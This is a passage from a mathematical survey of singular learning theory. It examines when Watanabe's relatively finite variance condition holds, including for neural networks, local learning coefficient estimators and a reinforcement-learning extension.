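where μ is the expected maximum of a set of jointly normal variables with mean zero, one for each optimal distribution. For two optimal distributions, μ = √(V/2π), where V is the variance under q of the difference between their log densities. If the generalization loss has a regular expansion in n, its average is L_0 − μ/(2√n), with a smaller error.

In a minimal example, the true distribution is N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model contains only N(1,1) and N(−1,1), with equal prior probability. Their log densities differ by 2x, so V = 4 and μ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. At n = 10,000, the term −μ√n is about −80. This term comes from selecting the candidate that fits the data better. If s is the sum of the data, that candidate's total loss is lower by |s| than it would be at s = 0, and |s| averages about 80.

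The lower generalization loss comes from mixing the two optimal distributions, N(1,1) and N(−1,1). Because minus the logarithm is convex, the log loss of a mixture at every x is at most the weighted average of the two separate losses, and it is strictly lower wherever the two densities differ. An equal mixture places probability on both sides of zero, as the true distribution does. Its expected loss is 1.544, compared with L_0 = 1.919 for either distribution alone, and its divergence from the truth is 0.125, compared with 0.5. Nagayasu and Watanabe suggest instead that the posterior reduces the loss by selecting the optimal distribution nearest to the data. That selection accounts for the free energy but cannot explain better prediction, since both distributions have the same expected loss on new data.

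The posterior seldom mixes the candidates this evenly. The odds between them are e^(2s), and at n = 10,000 the less likely candidate has at least 1% of the posterior probability in only about 1.8% of samples. Those samples account for nearly all of the average improvement of μ/(2√n), or 0.004.

They are also the samples in which WAIC and cross-validation disagree. If s = 0, the true generalization loss is 0.37 below L_0, but cross-validation is about 0.37 above L_0 and WAIC about 0.63 above L_0. Averaged over all samples, both criteria are correct to order 1/√n in this example. Nagayasu and Watanabe left open how WAIC and WBIC behave in general in such cases.

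Their own test used a single sigmoid unit to fit a function that rises, stays flat and then falls. The unit can fit the rise or the fall but not both, which gives two mirror-image optima. For samples of 100 to 600 points, the difference between the simulated free energy and the formula stayed bounded, as the theory requires.

They also predicted that no other failure of relatively finite variance would produce terms larger than √n in the free energy or 1/√n in the generalization loss. A step in the WBIC proof implies part of this, that such terms cannot reduce the free energy by more than order √n. On a bounded parameter set, the random part of the summed excess loss is at most of order √n for all parameters at once, so no parameter can fit the sample better than w_0 by more than that order.

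An exact tie between different distributions usually requires a symmetry like the one in these examples, but a near tie has the same effect until the sample size n is large. If the true mean is 0.01 instead of 0, one candidate is better, but its expected advantage exceeds the noise only when n is above about 10,000.

### "All models are wrong"

Watanabe went beyond realizability on the grounds that nobody believes the model contains the true distribution. In his 2022 papers, he takes up the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, he writes that a person who chooses a model and a prior knows that both are "only fictional candidates". The theory should therefore evaluate the choice from outside, whatever the true distribution q(x) may be.

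Watanabe supports this with Bruno de Finetti's theorem. A model and prior imply that the order of the data does not matter. The theorem states that any such sequence behaves as if a distribution q(x) were first drawn at random and each data point were then drawn independently from it. The chosen model and prior are one special case, so Watanabe considers it contradictory to use them while denying that an unknown q(x) exists. The argument justifies talking about q(x), but it does not show that q(x) lies outside the model, because applying the theorem to the statistician's own model and prior only recovers them. Watanabe's case for unrealizability relies on Box's remark instead.

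If all models are wrong, only the unrealizable regular and unrealizable singular cases remain, and relatively finite variance is automatic only in the regular one. But Watanabe describes almost all models with hidden or layered structure as singular. In the same paper he states that the condition does not hold in general when the true distribution is both unrealizable and singular, and he restricts his results to cases where it does. His main assumption therefore needs separate justification only in the unrealizable singular case, which he regards as typical.

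Watanabe is less careful in the companion paper on unknown information sources, where he assumes only that all optimal parameters give the same distribution, yet presents the formulas as valid for unrealizable and singular cases. The planar counterexample meets that assumption, but its generalization loss differs from L_0 by a term of order n^(−2/3), not the λ/n that the formulas predict. The proofs he cites, in the 2010 paper and the 2018 book, also require relatively finite variance. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024), Watanabe again lists this condition as an additional assumption and warns that the free energy behaves differently without it.

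## 2020–2026: whether the condition holds for neural networks

Relatively finite variance may fail for neural networks for two reasons. First, the true distribution q(x) is probably unrealizable, because real data are unlikely to come from any exact setting of a network's weights. Second, training may stop at a local minimum w* with a higher loss than the best parameter elsewhere. Within a small ball around w*, the optimal distribution is p(x|w*), which differs from q(x), so the local problem is unrealizable even if some distant parameter gives q(x) exactly. For example, suppose we add to the failing planar model a separate range of parameters that includes the true mean. The enlarged model is realizable, but the condition still fails near a = 0 because the model is unchanged there.

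Researchers who apply the theory to deep learning have described its assumptions differently. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) called realizability "critical to standard results" and referred readers to Watanabe's 2018 book for the case where it fails. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote that for real data it is "unclear how reasonable" relatively finite variance is. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) called it "a mild variance bound". But Levine's theorem also assumes that the model contains the true distribution, which makes the bound almost automatic. For real data, the bound can be very restrictive.

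### The condition for regression

Murfet and colleagues treat a network as a regression model, in which y is the network's output g_w(x) plus normal noise with variance 1. Let r(x) be the true average of y at input x, let g_0 be the network function closest to r, and write ‖·‖² for the average square over inputs. The log density ratio is

f = ½(g_w − g_0)² − (g_w − g_0)(y − g_0),

and its average K is half the difference between ‖r − g_w‖² and ‖r − g_0‖². If the functions are bounded and the real noise has a variance between two positive constants, the average of f² lies between two constant multiples of ‖g_w − g_0‖². Relatively finite variance then means that, for some c > 0 and all g_w near the optimum,

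‖r − g_w‖² − ‖r − g_0‖² ≥ c ‖g_w − g_0‖².

The excess squared error must be at least a positive constant times the squared distance between the network's function and the best one. This is the Bernstein condition with power 1 from *Fast rates in statistical and online learning*.

The inequality holds with c = 1 if the set of network functions is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Move a small step from g_0 towards g_w. Since g_0 is the closest function to r, this step cannot reduce the squared error, so the average of (g_w − g_0)(g_0 − r) cannot be negative. Expanding the square gives

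‖r − g_w‖² = ‖r − g_0‖² + ‖g_w − g_0‖² + 2 · average of (g_w − g_0)(g_0 − r),

and dropping the last term leaves the inequality. A similar argument covers classifiers and language models, which output probabilities. If their distributions form a convex set, the average of p(x|w)/p_0(x) under q is at most 1. K is then at least the average of f + e^(−f) − 1, which for bounded f is at least a constant times the average of f².

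The set of functions a network can represent is generally not convex. A network with one hidden unit can produce tanh(x) and tanh(3x), for example, but not their average, which needs two units. The condition is in doubt only when the hidden weights are trained. If they are fixed and only the output weights are trained, the set is convex and the condition holds for every true function.

Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. The condition fails for a single unit that computes sin(x + w) when x is uniform over a full period and the true function is zero, because every w has the same squared error, ½, but different values of w give different functions. If we also train an output weight a, the functions a·sin(x + w) fill the plane spanned by sin x and cos x, and the condition holds. An output weight does not always help, though, since the sigmoid unit in Nagayasu and Watanabe's test has two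 different best fits.

When the functions near g_0 form a smooth curve or surface, the condition fails near g_0 only by coincidence. Let N be the acceleration of a unit-speed path through g_0. As the path approaches g_0, the ratio of excess squared error to squared distance from g_0 tends to 1 minus the average of (r − g_0)N. This limit is zero only if the true function r is in exactly the right position relative to the path. As in the planar model, almost any shift of r removes the coincidence, but c may still be very small.

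The matrices I and J from the regular theory give a partial test. The condition fails if some direction v has vᵀJv = 0 but vᵀIv > 0, because moving along v then changes the distribution to first order while the loss has no curvature in that direction. This happens in the failing planar model, where J = 0 and I = 1. The condition holds if the optimal parameters form a smooth surface on which the distribution is constant and the loss curves upward in every direction away from it. Murfet and colleagues call realizable models with this kind of loss minimally singular, and note that neural networks are not minimally singular in general. The remaining minima, where some direction changes the distribution only to second or higher order, need individual checks.

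### What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient λ(w*) is the volume exponent of a single minimum w*, computed from the parameters in a small ball around w* that have loss close to L(w*). The volume law requires the expected loss to be analytic, but not relatively finite variance. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave λ(w*) unchanged. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the rank of the Hessian at any local minimum is at most 2λ(w*), again without assuming realizability. In the planar model where relatively finite variance fails, the rank is 0 and 2λ is ½.

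Connecting this exponent to learning requires relatively finite variance. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau and colleagues use this condition to show that the free energy of the ball is nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n, up to smaller terms. They also assume that no other minimum in the ball with the same loss has a smaller coefficient. Muta and Imaizumi note that the evidence linking generalization to the local coefficient had been experimental. Their second theorem uses the coefficient to bound the number of functions needed to approximate all the loss functions near a global minimum. But they assume that the network attains the lowest error of any function, which in standard regression and classification amounts to realizability.

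The estimator for trained networks adapts WBIC to one minimum:

λ̂(w*) = nβ [average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

The average is over a posterior flattened by β, with an added penalty (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² that keeps w near w*. Lau and colleagues sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds normal noise to each step. They conjecture that replacing the ball with the penalty does not change the coefficient when γ is suitable. The minimum of the expected loss is unknown, so users substitute the trained parameter, which depends on the same data as L_n. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments.

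They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum gave lower estimates and better test accuracy. This suggests the estimate tracks something relevant on real data, but a correlation across training settings does not test the prediction that the loss is L_0 + λ/n.

### The estimator when the condition fails

In the failing planar model, the second derivative of the summed excess loss at the fitted parameter a* is 6na*², which grows as n^(2/3). It still grows without limit when multiplied by β = 1/log n, so the flattened posterior becomes normal around a*. The average loss under this posterior, multiplied by n, exceeds its minimum by 1/(2β), so the estimate λ̂ tends to ½ rather than to the volume exponent ¼.

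Centering the estimator on the optimal parameter, a = 0, gives a worse result. The average estimate is then about ½ − 0.495 n^(1/3)/log n, or roughly −3 for a million data points.

The free energy has yet another coefficient, ⅓. Its penalty relative to the training loss at a* is half the logarithm of the second derivative, or ⅓ log n.

| Quantity in the failing planar model | Limiting value |
|---|---|
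| Volume exponent at a = 0 | 1/4 |
| Estimate centered on a*, β = 1/log n | 1/2 |
| Estimate centered on a*, β = 1/√n | 1/4 |
| Coefficient of log n in F_n − nL_n(a*) | 1/3 |

Under relatively finite variance, noise can lower the total training loss of the best-fitting parameter by only a bounded amount, so multiplying by a β that tends to zero removes the effect. Here the reduction grows as n^(1/3), too fast for β = 1/log n to suppress. A smaller β, such as 1/√n, suppresses it and recovers the volume exponent, but not the free energy. If an estimate changes markedly with β, the condition may have failed, although other causes are possible.

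### Tests and theorems with a known truth

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without any nonlinearity between them. The estimates matched the exact learning coefficients, which Miki Aoyagi had derived, for networks with up to 100 million parameters. No exact value was available for a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 20 units, so Furman and Lau compared the estimator with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. The two agreed for samples of 100 to 100,000 points. The data in the nonlinear test came from a network with known weights, and the exact values for linear networks also assume a true parameter. Relatively finite variance therefore holds in both tests, so they don't show how the estimator behaves without it.

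Recent theorems about nonlinear networks also assume realizability. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ. For tanh units with one input and one output, and a true function of zero, the calculation subtracts 1, 3, 5 and so on, the powers in the series for tanh, from the number of hidden units until nothing is left. The number of subtractions gives 2λ, with a partial last subtraction counted as a fraction. Two units allow one subtraction and a third of the next, so λ = 2/3, as in Watanabe's early calculation. A hundred units allow ten subtractions, so λ = 5, compared with 100 for a regular model with the same 200 parameters. The bound agrees with the known exact values for one input but can overestimate λ for more inputs.

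Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, studies wide networks that learn the zero function from noisy data. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, training only the output weights gives a generalization loss about 500,000/n above its minimum. Training both layers doubles the number of trained parameters but reduces the excess to at most about 13,737/n. Watanabe presents this excess as the error due to redundant units, which is added to the approximation error and the error from the necessary units. The theorem covers only the zero function, which has no approximation error. When relatively finite variance fails, these errors need not add up, because the distance between the true distribution and the model can change the learning rate, as in the planar model.

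### Approximate singularities and finite data

In these theorems λ is small because many hidden units are redundant, but on real data the redundancy may disappear. If adding a hidden unit would always improve the best fit, no unit can be redundant at the global minimum, because the network could use a redundant unit to reduce its loss. Without exact redundancy, the minimum may be regular. If it is, relatively finite variance holds automatically, but λ is d/2, so the limiting law gives no advantage over counting parameters.

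This objection applies to the limit of infinite data, and a finite sample may be too small to reveal that a singularity is only approximate. For example, if K = a²b² + δ(a² + b²) with δ = 0.001, the second term makes the model regular, with λ = 1. But the near-optimal set K ≤ ε looks like the cross a²b² ≤ ε until ε falls to about δ, and it looks like a disc only below about δ². The estimator depends on the loss at a scale of roughly ε = (log n)/n, so it reflects the cross up to about 10,000 data points and the disc only beyond about 17 million.

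We can therefore read an estimate as a measure of degeneracy at the resolution the data allow. This interpretation suits real networks better than the limit does, and it does not require exact singularities. However, Watanabe's theorems do not establish how such an estimate relates to generalization, because they fix the true distribution and let n grow. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau and colleagues mention a related quantity, the learning capacity, which depends on n. Other researchers found that it levels off at very small and very large n, with a sharp transition in between.

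### Local minima in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It replaces the expected loss with the regret, which is the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions). The November 2026 version adapts relatively finite variance to local minima. The adapted condition requires the average squared change in an episode's contribution to the estimated regret to be at most a constant times the change in the true regret.

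At a global minimum, the condition holds if no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. That is true, for instance, if actions have predictable effects and some setting of the network gives an optimal policy. Each contribution then lies between zero and some bound B, so its square is at most B times the contribution, and averaging gives the condition. At other local minima, the argument fails because contributions can be positive or negative. Elliott and colleagues state that the condition "must be verified" at local minima that are degenerate and not global.

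Their predictions about learning in stages depend on such minima. If a simple policy has a smaller λ but a higher regret than a complex one, the free energy formula favors the simple policy until n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training could therefore settle on a simple policy that does not pursue the intended goal. If relatively finite variance fails at the simple policy's minimum, noise may add a term that grows faster than log n, which would invalidate the comparison.

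In their experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on an 11 × 11 grid, and the goal was often in the top-left corner. The agent's behavior went through three stages: moving up or left at random, heading for the corner and collecting the goal if it lay on the way, and going straight to the goal. Across 25 runs, the estimated local learning coefficient averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these stages, while the regret fell. The estimator is designed for a version of the free energy formula that uses the true regret instead of the sampled regret and needs no variance condition. The rising estimates are therefore evidence about the shape of the regret function, but they do not show which policy a posterior based on sampled episodes would give the most weight.

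The plateaus between stages may not be local minima. Levine explains that in deep linear networks, training pauses near saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. The volume of parameters with loss below L(w*) + ε then does not shrink to zero as ε goes to zero, so the definition of λ(w*) does not apply. Levine lists finding a suitable replacement as an open problem. Another is relating that replacement to gradient descent, since Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning.
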